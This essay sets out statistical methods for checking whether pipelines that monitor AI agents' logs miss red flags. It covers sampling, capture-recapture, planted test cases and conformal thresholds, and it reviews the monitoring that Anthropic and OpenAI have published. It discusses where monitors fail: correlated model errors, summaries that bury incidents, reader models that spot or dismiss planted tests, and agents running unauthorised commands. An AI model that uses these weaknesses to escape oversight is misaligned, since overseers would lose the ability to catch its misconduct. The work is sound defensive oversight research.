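The share of discarded records that must be read to rule out a given number of misses barely depends on how many records there are. In its wider scan, Anthropic set aside some 472 million unflagged transcripts. Ruling out three missed break-ins would have required reading about 300 million of them. A sample of 3,000 containing no break-ins would have been consistent with up to roughly 470,000 missed ones.

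Small samples are more useful when an overseer takes them regularly. Reading 3,000 records a week takes about four hours. After a year of clean samples from similar weeks, the overseer would have read 156,000 records, and the upper bound would fall to about 19 misses in an average week. If the pipeline finds 20 red flags each week, its recall would then be at least 51%. This calculation assumes that the pipeline and the red flags stayed much the same all year, so it does little to rule out misses of a new kind of event that first appears in December.

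Sampling also works well when misses are fairly common. In the phishing example, 24 of the 882 cleared emails were malicious, so a random sample of 200 would include about five of them. If the agent's recall fell from 80% to 40%, a sample of the same size would include about 15. Analysts who judged the emails correctly could notice such a change within a week or two, with about eight hours of work a week.

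### When medical reviewers stop reading

Researchers who write systematic reviews, which collect all the studies on a medical question, have a similar problem. A database search can return thousands of articles, of which perhaps one in a hundred is relevant. Screening software learns from the researchers' decisions and puts the articles most likely to be relevant first. At some point the researchers stop reading and discard the rest unread.

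Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, compared several rules for deciding when to stop screening. They replayed 21 completed screening projects 100 times each and recorded how often each rule stopped before researchers had found 95% of the relevant articles.

| Stopping rule | Stopped too early | Reading saved |
|---|---|---|
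| Stop after 50 irrelevant articles in a row | 39% | 41% on average |
| Estimate the total from an initial sample, and stop on finding 95% of it | 40% | Most often none |
| Read a random sample of the remaining articles, and stop once it rules out a recall below 95% | 3% | 15% on average |
| Apply the same test to the latest articles in the ranking | 1% | 17% on average |

The first rule, which resembles what a tired reviewer does naturally, can fail badly. Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues (2024), in *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria*, report that in the worst 5% of runs, stopping by this rule left reviewers with 53% of the relevant articles or fewer. They argue that a rule should aim for a stated recall with a stated confidence, rather than depend on a number, such as 50 irrelevant records in a row, that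 nobody can choose well without already knowing the answer.

The second rule fails because a sample gives a noisy estimate of how many rare items there are. In one of Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's examples, 500 of 20,000 articles are relevant, and researchers start by estimating that number from a random sample of 1,000. In 48% of cases, their estimate would be so low that they stopped too early, and in 29% it would be so high that they never reached their target and read every article.

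In *When to stop reviewing*, Kempny, Annac and colleagues (2026) got similar results from a larger and more recent test, which ran 35,000 simulated screenings on five collections. To find every relevant study, researchers would have had to read an average of 3% of one collection and 77% of another, so no fixed percentage worked for both. Estimating the total from an initial sample worked reliably in 2% of the simulations, and in one it led to stopping with 84 relevant studies unread. Requiring that every relevant study be found is stricter than requiring 95% recall, but it is close to what an overseer wants for serious red flags.

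Many researchers do not report how they decided when to stop screening. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* looked at 96 reviews that had let software exclude articles, and 57 did not name a stopping rule.

The safer rules save little reading when relevant articles are rare. One of Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's collections had 47 relevant articles among 5,999. Researchers who used the software found 45 of them, or 96%, after reading only 970. To confirm that they had reached 95%, they had to rule out three or more relevant articles among the remaining 5,029. By the same formula, that requires reading about 3,200 more articles, more than three times as many as they had already read.

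### Repeating the test until it passes

Legal teams often search until they think they are done, then draw a sample from the discarded records. If the sample contains nothing relevant, they stop. Otherwise, they search further and draw a new sample. Lewis and colleagues point out that this procedure is biased, because the team can try again after every failed sample but stops at the first one that passes.

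Suppose a bad pile has a 5% chance of producing a clean sample. If the team draws five fresh samples and its extra searching barely improves the pile, the chance of at least one clean result is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. With ten samples, it is 40%. An overseer who changes a prompt after each failed test and resamples has the same problem. She should fix the number of attempts in advance and require a larger sample for each one.

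Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen also test repeatedly and admit they did not formally correct for it. They consider it a limited concern because their rule stopped too early in only 3% of the simulations, within the 5% they allowed. Lewis and colleagues want a guarantee that does not rely on simulations, and they found that almost all earlier rules lacked one. In court cases, judges have penalised parties for missing the recall they had promised.

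Their own rule starts with a random sample of relevant documents, which a separate team identifies and keeps secret from the main reviewers. The reviewers then search the collection and stop once they have found enough of these documents. For 80% recall with 95% confidence, they have to find all 14 in a sample of 14, 28 of 30, or 45 of 50. Finding all 14 is enough because a search with a recall below 80% would do so less than 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4%, of the time.

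This method requires someone to first find 14 relevant documents by random sampling. In one of Lewis and colleagues' test categories, about one document in 400 was relevant, so finding each one meant reviewing about 410 irrelevant documents. If red flags make up one record in 100,000, finding 14 would mean reviewing about 1.4 million records, more than the whole weekend's log. Overseers can avoid this search by planting red flags instead, which the next section covers.

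### Reading more where suspicion is higher

With a simple random sample, nearly all the records people read are ones that almost certainly don't matter. In stratified sampling, people divide the discarded records into groups, read a larger share of the more suspicious ones, and correct for the uneven shares when they estimate the number of misses. If they read one record in five from a group, each red flag they find there counts as five.

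In the example with 998,000 discarded records, suppose a scoring program picks out the 10,000 most suspicious. The overseer still has people read 3,000 records, but takes 2,000 of them from this group.

| Group | Records | Read | Each find counts as | Red flags found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most suspicious | 10,000 | 2,000 | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| All others | 988,000 | 1,000 | 988 | 0 | 0 |

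The estimate is 15 misses. The pipeline found 20 red flags, so its estimated recall is 20 / 35, or 57%. If the 15 misses were all in the suspicious group, a simple random sample of 3,000 would have had a 96% chance of containing none of them. If it had contained any, it would probably have contained just one, and the overseer would have estimated 333 misses.

The three finds also show, with 95% confidence, that the suspicious group contains at least five red flags, so recall is at most 80%. Proving that a pipeline is bad is much easier than proving that it is good, because a few finds are enough.

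But the method raises the upper bound. The overseer read only 1,000 of the other 988,000 records, so there could be almost 3,000 red flags among them, three times as many as with the simple sample. The estimate of 15 is reliable only if the scoring program put nearly all the misses in the suspicious group. Finding a single red flag in the sample from the other group would raise the estimate from 15 to about 1,000. The overseer should therefore report the results for each group as well as the total.

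If the score comes from the same model that discarded the records, the red flags that model dismissed most confidently will end up in the group that people hardly read. A better score uses other information, such as whether the record involves a password file or whether two models disagreed about it. For security alerts, a good suspicious group would be those that an AI agent closed after a search returned nothing, because many of the missed attacks in Tsegai and colleagues' test were of this kind.

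Weighted sampling takes the same idea further by giving every record its own chance of selection. Each relevant record found then counts as one divided by its chance. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) describes AutoStop, which gives higher-ranked documents a higher chance and uses the results to estimate how many relevant ones exist. It also calculates how uncertain the estimate is, so users can choose a confidence level. However, it needs about 20 gigabytes of memory for 15,000 documents, and the requirement grows with the square of the number of documents. A million records would need roughly 90 terabytes, so dividing the discarded records into a few groups is more practical for large logs.

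Sampling also takes people's time away from searching. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) notes that methods which mix random selection into a search make the search less effective. An overseer with four hours a week might spend most of them on the suspicious group, where she will probably find something, and the rest on the other records.

### Comparing two independent readers

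Capture-recapture comes from ecology, where researchers estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting how many fish in the next catch have marks. To estimate the number of red flags, two readers search the same records without seeing each other's results.

Suppose the first reader finds 12 red flags, the second finds 10, and eight are on both lists. The second reader found eight of the first reader's 12, or two-thirds. If this is also her success rate on the red flags that the first reader missed, her 10 finds are two-thirds of the total:

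12 × 10 / 8 = 15

The two readers found 14 different red flags between them, which leaves an estimated one that both missed. Unlike an elusion test, this method requires no reading beyond the two searches. It works even when red flags are extremely rare, as long as the readers find a reasonable number.

Medical researchers have tried capture-mark-recapture on systematic reviews. Kastner, Straus and colleagues estimated that 49 eligible articles existed for a review that had found 42. Another team, in *Capture-mark-recapture to estimate the number of missed articles for systematic reviews*, estimated that a review with 40 articles had missed three, with a plausible range of zero to six. Neither figure proves that the missing articles exist, and Kastner and colleagues wanted more studies before anyone relied on the method to decide when to stop searching.

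#### Why shared blind spots make the estimate too low

The calculation assumes that the readers' misses are unrelated. Suppose the records contain 30 red flags, 15 that are easy to recognise and 15 so oddly worded that neither reader notices them. The readers could still find 12 and 10 with eight in common, and the estimate would still be 15. They would think they had found 93% of the red flags when they had found 47%.

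This is a serious problem if both readers are AI models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

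Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found the same with newer models in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were unrelated.

If two models read logs with the same pattern of errors, capture-recapture would fail almost completely. Out of 100 red flags, each model would find 92. Unrelated errors would leave fewer than one that both missed, but at 7.7 times that rate they would both miss about five. They would have 89 finds in common and 95 between them, and the estimate would be

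92 × 92 / 89 = 95

The overseer would conclude that nothing was left. Choosing between two answers is a different task from finding red flags, so the real overlap could be larger or smaller, but there is little reason to assume it is zero.

Adding more AI readers helps less than their number suggests, because their errors are correlated. Hossain and colleagues made ten judges by giving each of five small open-weight models two different prompts. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so together they provided only about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. Using leading models from different companies did not help, because they shared about as many errors as Google's models shared with each other. A leading model's errors were much less correlated with those of a small open-weight model, at 0.07. The second reader in a capture-recapture test should therefore be as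 different as possible from the first. A weaker model, a keyword filter or a person can work, even if it finds fewer red flags.

Human sources of information can overlap too. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* warns that French hospital doctors often both record a disease in the hospital database and report it to the other registers. If a doctor fails to recognise a case, it is missing from all of these sources, and the estimated number of cases is too low. The review recommends using at least three sources, because a third can reveal whether the first two overlap too much. But it can't reveal the kinds of cases that all three miss. The clearest example is a log entry that never reached the store, which no sample of the discarded records will contain either.

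### Errors by the people who read the sample

The calculations so far assume that people recognise every red flag they read and never mistake a harmless record for one. When red flags are rare, even a few false positives can greatly inflate the estimate. If readers wrongly flag one in every 1,000 harmless records, a sample of 3,000 will produce about three false finds. The overseer would then estimate about 1,000 misses in a pile that may contain none.

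The error can be much larger when records are hard to judge. Analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial who worked without AI called 35% of one group of harmless emails malicious. At that rate, they would wrongly flag about 68 emails in a sample of 200 cleared emails, far more than the five that really were malicious. A more experienced person can easily correct these false finds by re-examining everything the readers marked.

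Red flags that the readers overlook make the pipeline look better than it is, and they are harder to deal with because nobody knows which records to check again. If readers recognise 70% of red flags, as the radiologists did when cancers were rare, the clean sample of 3,000 could still mean up to about 1,400 misses instead of 1,000. To rule out three or more, people would have to read 90% of the pile (63% / 0.7). If they recognised only 59%, like the reviewers in one of the legal studies that Grossman and Cormack cite, even reading the whole pile would not be enough, because they would overlook all three red flags 7% of the time (0.41³).

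Having two people read each record reduces these errors but does not eliminate them. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* describes a medical review in which pairs of screeners wrongly excluded 11 of 134 eligible studies. The researchers recovered all 11 by checking the reference lists of the studies they had included. Overseers can similarly use a network log to find wrongly discarded transcripts.

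*Evaluation of semi-automated record screening methods for systematic reviews* notes that tired screeners probably made errors in the decisions that researchers use to test screening software. The recall figures for such software are therefore somewhat uncertain.

People may also have missed red flags before the elusion test began. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that sampling only the null set can make recall look too high, and advises also sampling the documents that reviewers read and rejected. In the million-record example, people read 2,000 records, found 20 red flags and dismissed the other 1,980. If they recognise 80% of the red flags they see, they missed about five among those 1,980, and recall is at most 80% even if the null set contains no red flags.

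Those 1,980 records are probably the best place to start. They contain about one red flag per 400 records, a far higher rate than in the rest of the pile, and a second person can read them all in under three hours. The second reader should not know what the first reader decided. The overseer can mix in planted cases to estimate how many red flags the second reader misses.

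## Testing the pipeline with planted cases

When red flags are rare, a random sample contains too few of them to measure a pipeline's recall. An overseer can instead plant red flags herself. She knows how many she inserted and where, so she can count how many reach a person and find out which stage dropped the others.

In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026), researchers tested their monitoring of AI agents on 120 sets of made-up financial audit documents. They found that 100 errors they had inserted looked statistically the same as clean documents. They could discover this only because they knew where the errors were, and anyone else would probably have thought nothing was wrong.

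### Fictional weapons in real luggage

Airports have used planted cases for more than 25 years. Screeners who inspect X-ray images of luggage almost never see a bomb, and people miss more of what they rarely see. Threat image projection (TIP) is software that adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a weapon or explosive to the scan of a real passenger's bag. It records whether the screener noticed the image and tells her the result. Screeners therefore see threats more often and get feedback they would otherwise hardly ever get. Airports also use TIP to identify screeners who miss too many threats. Many countries require it, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022).

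Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) described the software as American airports were introducing it. The software could also insert a whole fictional bag among the real ones, and it stored each screener's responses so the Federal Aviation Administration could judge how well security teams were doing.

The stored responses can show when screeners start to miss more threats. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter on aviation security research, describes a study of TIP data from airport checkpoints. When the workload was high, screeners' detection rate had dropped by 2% after ten minutes, and it fell faster as the shift went on.

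Researchers would need about 3,800 fictional threats in each period to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a detection rate of 88% from one of 90%. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* therefore recommends pooling data before judging anyone, and using a large library of threats that represents what screeners are supposed to find. An overseer who plants two cases a week won't have enough data to detect such a small change in her reviewers' performance.

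TIP images are also not always convincing. Screeners rated a representative sample for Riz à Porta and colleagues' study, and 24% of the images looked artificial. If screeners caught all of those because they looked odd, but only 70% of the realistic ones, their measured detection rate would be

0.24 × 100% + 0.76 × 70% = 77%

which is seven points too high. Monichetti and Snyder (2000), in *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation*, planned a check for this at the US aviation regulator. Screeners would search for real threat items as well as fictional ones, and the researchers would compare hits, misses and false alarms. If screeners find the fictional threats more often than the real ones, the fictional ones are too easy.

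TIP tests only the person at the screen, but an overseer also needs to test the stages before the reviewer. Medical laboratories are a closer precedent. American laboratories have to process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patients' samples, as Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues note in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026).

### Following a planted case from log to decision

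A test of the whole pipeline takes five steps.

1. Choose several types of red flag and write down, before the test, what counts as catching each one.
2. Insert each case before the first stage, on the machine that writes the log. A case that enters at the summary stage can't reveal a fault in collection or search. Keep a register of the cases where neither the reviewers nor the pipeline's models can read it.
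3. Follow each case through the stages. Software can check whether the record reached the store, whether the search returned it and whether triage escalated it. A person has to judge whether the summary describes the event clearly enough for a reader to recognise it. A planted case that appears only as part of "routine configuration changes" is a miss.
4. Record the first stage that lost the case, or the time it took to reach a decision.
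5. Remove the case before anyone acts on it. Once the reviewer has recorded her decision, software tells her that the case was a test, so she does not shut down a machine or accuse a colleague. The software then deletes it from the logs, the incident statistics and any data that might train future models.

The reviewer must commit to a decision before she learns whether the case is real. Otherwise she may start to assume that anything alarming is probably a test. Someone with access to the register should always be on call, since a real attack could begin during a test.

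Planted cases should stay rare. If the overseer added 100 of them to a weekend with ten real red flags, the summary would have to cover 110 red flags instead of ten, and the reviewer would quickly learn to expect them. She would then probably miss fewer than usual, as the radiologists did when half of their mammograms showed cancer. Two planted cases a weekend would interfere much less, but planting 100 would take almost a year.

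### An example with 100 cases

Suppose that after 50 weekends the register shows the following.

| Stage | Cases that arrived | Cases lost | Cases passed on | Recall of the stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | 100 | 4 | 96 | 96% |
| Search | 96 | 12 | 84 | 88% |
| Summary | 84 | 21 | 63 | 75% |
| Triage | 63 | 6 | 57 | 90% |
| Human reading | 57 | 9 | 48 | 84% |

The pipeline's recall on the planted cases is 48%, with a 95% range of about 38% to 58%. Because every case went through the whole pipeline, this figure already accounts for any overlap between the stages' misses.

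The table also shows that improving the summary stage would help most. If that stage lost nothing, overall recall would rise to about 64%, assuming that the rescued cases did as well in the later stages as the others. A flawless reviewer would raise it only to 57%. If the overseer had looked only at the final result, she might have trained the reviewer instead of improving the summaries.

An overall recall figure can still hide a blind spot. Suppose the 100 cases consisted of five types with 20 cases each, and the pipeline caught 18, 14, 10, 5 and 1 of them respectively. Overall recall is 48%, but recall for the last type is 5%, and even allowing for chance it is unlikely to be above 25%. The overall figure also depends on the overseer's choice to plant equal numbers of each type. If 80% of real red flags were of the first type and 5% were of each other type, the same pipeline would catch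 about 80% of them. The overseer rarely knows the real mix, so she should report recall for each type separately.

### How many cases are enough

If every planted case reaches a decision, the formula for a clean sample gives the minimum recall that the result supports. A pipeline with 95% recall would catch all 59 of 59 cases slightly less than 5% of the time (0.95⁵⁹), so 59 cases without a miss support a recall of at least 95% with 95% confidence. Supporting a recall of at least 99% at the same confidence takes 299 cases without a miss. Allowing one or two misses requires more cases.

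| Recall to support | Cases needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The calculation does not depend on the base rate, so planting 59 cases takes far less work than reading most of the discarded pile. However, the result applies only to red flags like the ones planted. To support the 95% figure for each of five types of red flag, the overseer needs 59 cases of each, or 295 in total.

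A pipeline with a true recall of 99% still has a 45% chance of missing at least one of 59 cases, so a good pipeline can easily fail the strictest version of the test, which allows no misses. The overseer should decide in advance how many misses to accept, because adding cases after a failure until the result looks better creates the same bias as resampling until a test passes.

The cases also have to differ from each other. Suppose a model writes 30 variations on each of ten templates. If the results within a template have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 cases provide about as much information as

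300 / (1 + 29 × 0.5) = 19

independent ones.

At two planted cases a weekend, 59 cases take about seven months and 299 take almost three years. The automated stages can be tested faster. The overseer can insert several hundred cases into copies of old logs, one per copy so that no case displaces another in the summary, and run the copies through the pipeline overnight without showing them to anyone. The live test is then needed mainly to measure collection and human reading.

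### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

AI developers already plant cases to test the models that monitor their own agents, but they have published little about what happens after a monitor flags something. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, examined offline monitoring, in which a model reads transcripts after the agent has acted and people review what the model flags. As far as GovAI knew, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published anything about their offline monitoring.

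Anthropic had reported how often its monitors flagged synthetic cases, but not how many of those cases got through the later filters to a person. Pistillo and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research cite Anthropic's figures of roughly 100,000 flagged transcripts a week, of which people review about 50. Only about one flag in 2,000 reaches a person, so even if a monitor flagged every synthetic case, people might not see any of them.

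OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. GovAI points out that this is weak evidence of the monitor's recall if employees catch only obvious cases. Suppose agents misbehaved in 100 runs and employees noticed the ten most blatant. A monitor that flagged those ten and 30 of the others would catch everything the employees caught, but its recall would be only 40%.

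A more recent Anthropic result has a similar limit. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude assess the safety of each conversation right after responding. Claude flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Zhang and colleagues also mention that self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. But the percentages only measure agreement with the classifier, which misses some cases itself. Planted cases avoid this problem because the overseer knows the right answer without relying on another detector.

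GovAI recommends that companies

1. report what fraction of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment;
2. report what fraction of synthetic cases the pipeline sends to human review;
3. report what fraction of those cases the reviewers escalate;
4. report how long it takes to detect an attack; and
5. make the synthetic cases similar to the real attacks they might face, since the second and third figures are informative only if they are.

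Both companies have since published more, but neither had met all five recommendations by November 2026. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* gives the sampling rates for each kind of internal traffic, which covers much of the first recommendation. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's account of it, adds that roughly half of the tokens from agent setups went through the monitor that reads prompts as well as responses.

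Anthropic has partly followed the second recommendation by testing the filter that discards most of its monitors' flags. But Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission that it "did not run extensive evaluations of the recursive summarization and human review steps". Recursive summarisation means summarising summaries. On delays, Anthropic reports that people almost always review a transcript within a week of its creation.

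OpenAI has reported that it monitors its frontier models in "most" deployment settings. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, describe a three-week exercise in which outsiders estimated, among other things, how much of the agents' work the monitors covered. OpenAI's researchers and security staff received the detailed report. Pistillo and colleagues cite OpenAI's published timeline of one incident. The monitor flagged the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the run ended two and a half hours after the review began. The response was fast, but a single incident that the monitor caught can't show how long detection usually takes.

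The third recommendation remains open at both companies. Pistillo and colleagues knew of no published test of the human reviewers, and they note that OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work. They propose measuring the share of planted flaws that get past both the monitors and the reviewers, which is the whole-chain test described above. They also worry about surges in flags. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people kept reviewing 50 a week, the backlog would take almost two years to clear. Isolated planted cases would not reveal this weakness, so an overseer should occasionally plant many at once on a copy of the system.

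Outsiders could check the results. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that evaluators working inside a company should examine its review filters, how it handled past flags and how quickly people looked at them. It warns that the findings may soon be out of date because companies keep changing their monitoring. Outside scrutiny has sometimes been much lighter. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal report.

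### Do planted cases resemble real red flags?

Overseers can plant only the kinds of events that someone has thought of, and the search terms and summary prompt probably don't cover any other kinds either. The pipeline could therefore catch all 299 planted cases and still miss every real event of a kind nobody thought of. Overseers can reduce this problem in several ways, but none of them solves it.

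Real incidents are a good source of test cases because they contain details that a designer might not invent. Anthropic used four known break-ins this way, checking whether its wider scan found them again. The best incidents to use are ones discovered without the pipeline's help, for example through a complaint or a network log. The overseer should also change the names, times and wording, since her staff may have added a rule that matches the original exactly.

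Outsiders can write cases without knowing what the pipeline's designers had in mind. Apollo Research has done this for Anthropic and OpenAI by inserting failures of varying severity into real agent transcripts and measuring what the companies' automatic reviewers missed. A METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring in early 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities, according to the blogger's account. Outsiders help most if they see real logs but not the prompts or the earlier planted cases. But people who work on AI safety read much of the same research, so they may overlook the same things.

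The overseer can measure how well the pipeline catches unfamiliar anomalies by holding out some types of planted case from the engineers. Suppose she has 20 types, lets the engineers use ten to improve the pipeline, and keeps the other ten secret. If the pipeline then catches 95% of the cases from the familiar types and 60% from the secret ones, the 60% is a better guide to how it will perform on new kinds of event. AIDA's score on security alerts is more like a score on familiar types, because its designers had adjusted its instructions on similar alerts. The overseer needs new secret types once the engineers have studied the old ones and fixed the faults they revealed.

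Catching 59 cases of ten types is also weak evidence that the pipeline would catch an eleventh type. To support a claim that the pipeline catches 95% of *types*, the overseer would need to test 59 different types without a miss. Those types would have to be drawn at random from all the types that could occur, and nobody has a list of them.

Writing each case in five versions, from blatant to barely noticeable, makes the result less dependent on how difficult the designer happened to make the cases. The overseer gives each version to the pipeline separately. Suppose the pipeline catches 20, 19, 16, 9 and 3 of 20 cases at the five levels. Average recall is 67%, but the drop from 80% to 45% between the third and fourth levels is more informative. When a real incident is discovered, people who don't know whether the pipeline caught it can judge which level it belongs to. If most real incidents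 are at the fourth level, the overseer should expect recall of about 45%.

A random sample of the items the pipeline discarded can reveal a kind of problem that nobody thought to plant. Testers can then add that kind of problem to the planted cases.

### Has the reader model learned to spot the plants?

Planted records may differ from real ones in ways unrelated to the red flag. The timestamps may be too regular, or the cases may all share the style of the model that wrote them. Pistillo and colleagues warn that tests like these probably overstate real detection, because people and AI models both behave differently when they suspect a test. But the tests could also understate detection by a reader model, which might conclude "this is only a simulation" and dismiss a case as harmless, as Anthropic's monitor did with Mythos 5's malicious package.

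The most informative check is to plant harmless records as well. The overseer produces them in exactly the same way as the planted cases, but leaves out the red flag. If the reader model flags 1% of ordinary harmless records and 40% of the planted harmless ones, it is reacting to the way they were made. The overseer can then make a rough correction. Suppose the model flags 85% of the planted red flags. If the giveaway and the red flag work independently, the share it would have flagged without the giveaway is

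(0.85 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 75%

Another check is to train a simple classifier to separate the planted harmless records from ordinary ones. If the classifier does much better than chance, the planted records contain a giveaway that the reader model could be using, and the features the classifier relies on often show what to fix.

The overseer should also track recall over time. If the model's recall on old planted cases rises from 70% to 95% after an update, but its recall on newly written cases of similar difficulty stays at 70%, it has probably learned the old cases, perhaps because they ended up in its training data. Anthropic's faulty training-data filters show that such a leak can go unnoticed, so the overseer should retire old cases regularly and keep some that have never been in the company's logs.

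Finally, she can search the model's written reasoning for remarks that a record looks like a test. If she finds any, she has good reason to rewrite the case. Finding none proves little, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

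## What can be guaranteed, and what it costs

Planted cases show how well a pipeline has done so far. An overseer may also want a guarantee about the next red flag, for example that it has at most a 5% chance of going unseen. Software can guarantee that every event listed in advance reaches a person. For other events, a statistical method can limit the average miss rate, provided future red flags resemble past ones. A second reader also helps, though usually by less than you would expect from multiplying the two readers' miss rates.

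### Rules that software enforces

The strongest guarantee comes from an ordinary program that sends every event of a listed type straight to a person, whatever the summary contains. Suppose the list includes any command that switches off a backup job. In the earlier example, staff did this 200 times in three years, so the rule would add only one or two items a week to the reviewer's page. It would also catch the unauthorised command that a model trained on past reports would rank as unimportant.

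The rule catches only events that match it. If an agent left the backup job running but pointed it at an empty folder, nothing would appear on the page. The overseer could add a rule for that too, but someone would have to think of it first.

A second rule protects the records. In an append-only log, software can add entries but never change or delete them. One way to detect violations is to store with each entry a short fingerprint, calculated from that entry and the fingerprint before it. If anyone alters an old entry, the later fingerprints no longer match. The overseer has to keep a copy of the latest fingerprint where the agents can't reach it, because an intruder who controlled the whole log could recalculate every fingerprint. Even an intact log will be missing any event that the machine never recorded.

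A third rule requires every stage to account for each record it receives. If the search receives 1,000,000 entries and passes on 20,000, its discarded pile must hold exactly 980,000. If the pile holds 979,400, 600 entries are missing, and software should report that at the top of the page. The count can still match if the search discards all ten red flags.

Software can also enforce rules about decisions, such as AIDA's requirement that an empty search is not enough to close an alert. Any such rule can fail silently if someone turns it off, as happened with Anthropic's classifiers on the contractor platforms. As a simple precaution, a program can trigger each rule daily with a harmless test event and raise an alarm if the event does not arrive.

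### Setting a threshold with conformal risk control

Many red flags are too varied for a fixed rule to catch, so a model has to score how suspicious each record is, and someone has to decide which scores call for human review. Conformal prediction is a family of methods that use past cases with known answers to limit future errors. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extended it to other kinds of error, including the share of items missed. For an overseer, the method has five steps.

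1. Collect *n* known red flags, such as planted cases. Harmless records are not needed to control recall. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) likewise uses only false answers for calibration when the aim is to catch a given share of a language model's false answers.
2. Have the model score each red flag from 0 to 1.
3. For each possible threshold, work out the observed miss rate, which is the share of the known red flags that score below it.
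4. Choose the highest threshold that satisfies the following condition:

   (*n* / (*n* + 1)) × observed miss rate + 1 / (*n* + 1) ≤ target

5. Send every future record that scores at or above the threshold to a person.

If *k* of the *n* red flags score below the threshold, the left side is (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1). With 99 red flags, the overseer can allow four misses under a 5% target, because 5 / 100 is exactly 5%, and none under a 1% target. A 5% target requires at least 19 red flags, because with 18 the left side is 1 / 19, or 5.3%, even if the model catches them all.

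With four misses allowed, the threshold equals the fifth-lowest score among the 99 red flags. If the next red flag comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The pipeline misses it only if it ranks among the lowest five, which has a 5% chance. This chance does not depend on how good the model is.

The method also works in practice. Angelopoulos and colleagues applied it to a model that outlines growths in images of the bowel, aiming to miss no more than 10% of the growths' area on average. Across 1,000 random divisions of the images, each with 1,000 images used for calibration, the average miss rate was 9.9%.

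Even a bad model can meet the guarantee if it flags enough harmless items, which people then have to check. When Bedi and colleagues used a similar method to find unsupported statements in medical summaries, the small model Qwen3.5-4B met the target by flagging every sentence. A threshold that misses four of 99 red flags might also flag 0.2% of harmless log entries. In a log of a million entries, people would then have to check about 2,000 false alarms.

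### An average guarantee and a guarantee with confidence

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes explicit that the guarantee is an average over the calibration data as well as the new case. An overseer has only one calibration set, and its red flags may happen to be easy. With 99 cases and four misses allowed, the true miss rate will be above 5% for about 44% of calibration sets, and above 9% for about one in twenty.

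*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) offers a stricter guarantee. In one version of the method, the overseer starts with the most cautious threshold and tests whether the results would be very unlikely if the true miss rate were above the target. If so, she accepts it and tests the next, slightly riskier threshold, stopping at the first one that fails. If she allows a 5% chance of error, she can be 95% confident that every threshold she accepted meets the target.

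The extra confidence requires more cases. With 99 red flags and a 5% target, an exact test allows one miss instead of four. The table shows the minimum number of cases needed if the model catches every one.

| Target miss rate | Cases needed for the average guarantee | Cases needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

Both guarantees cover red flags as a group, so a good overall result can hide a type that the pipeline nearly always misses, as it can with planted cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that calibrating a threshold separately for each type and using the most cautious one controls the miss rate for every type. With five types and a 5% target, the overseer would need at least 95 cases, and the hardest type would determine how many records people have to read.

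#### Guaranteeing the whole pipeline

A guarantee for one stage does not cover the others, and *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) warns lawyers against considering only their software's recall. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) similarly notes that when one language model passes difficult questions to another, existing guarantees do not show how much each stage adds to the overall risk. If each of five stages can lose up to 5% of all red flags, the whole pipeline is guaranteed to keep only 75% of them.

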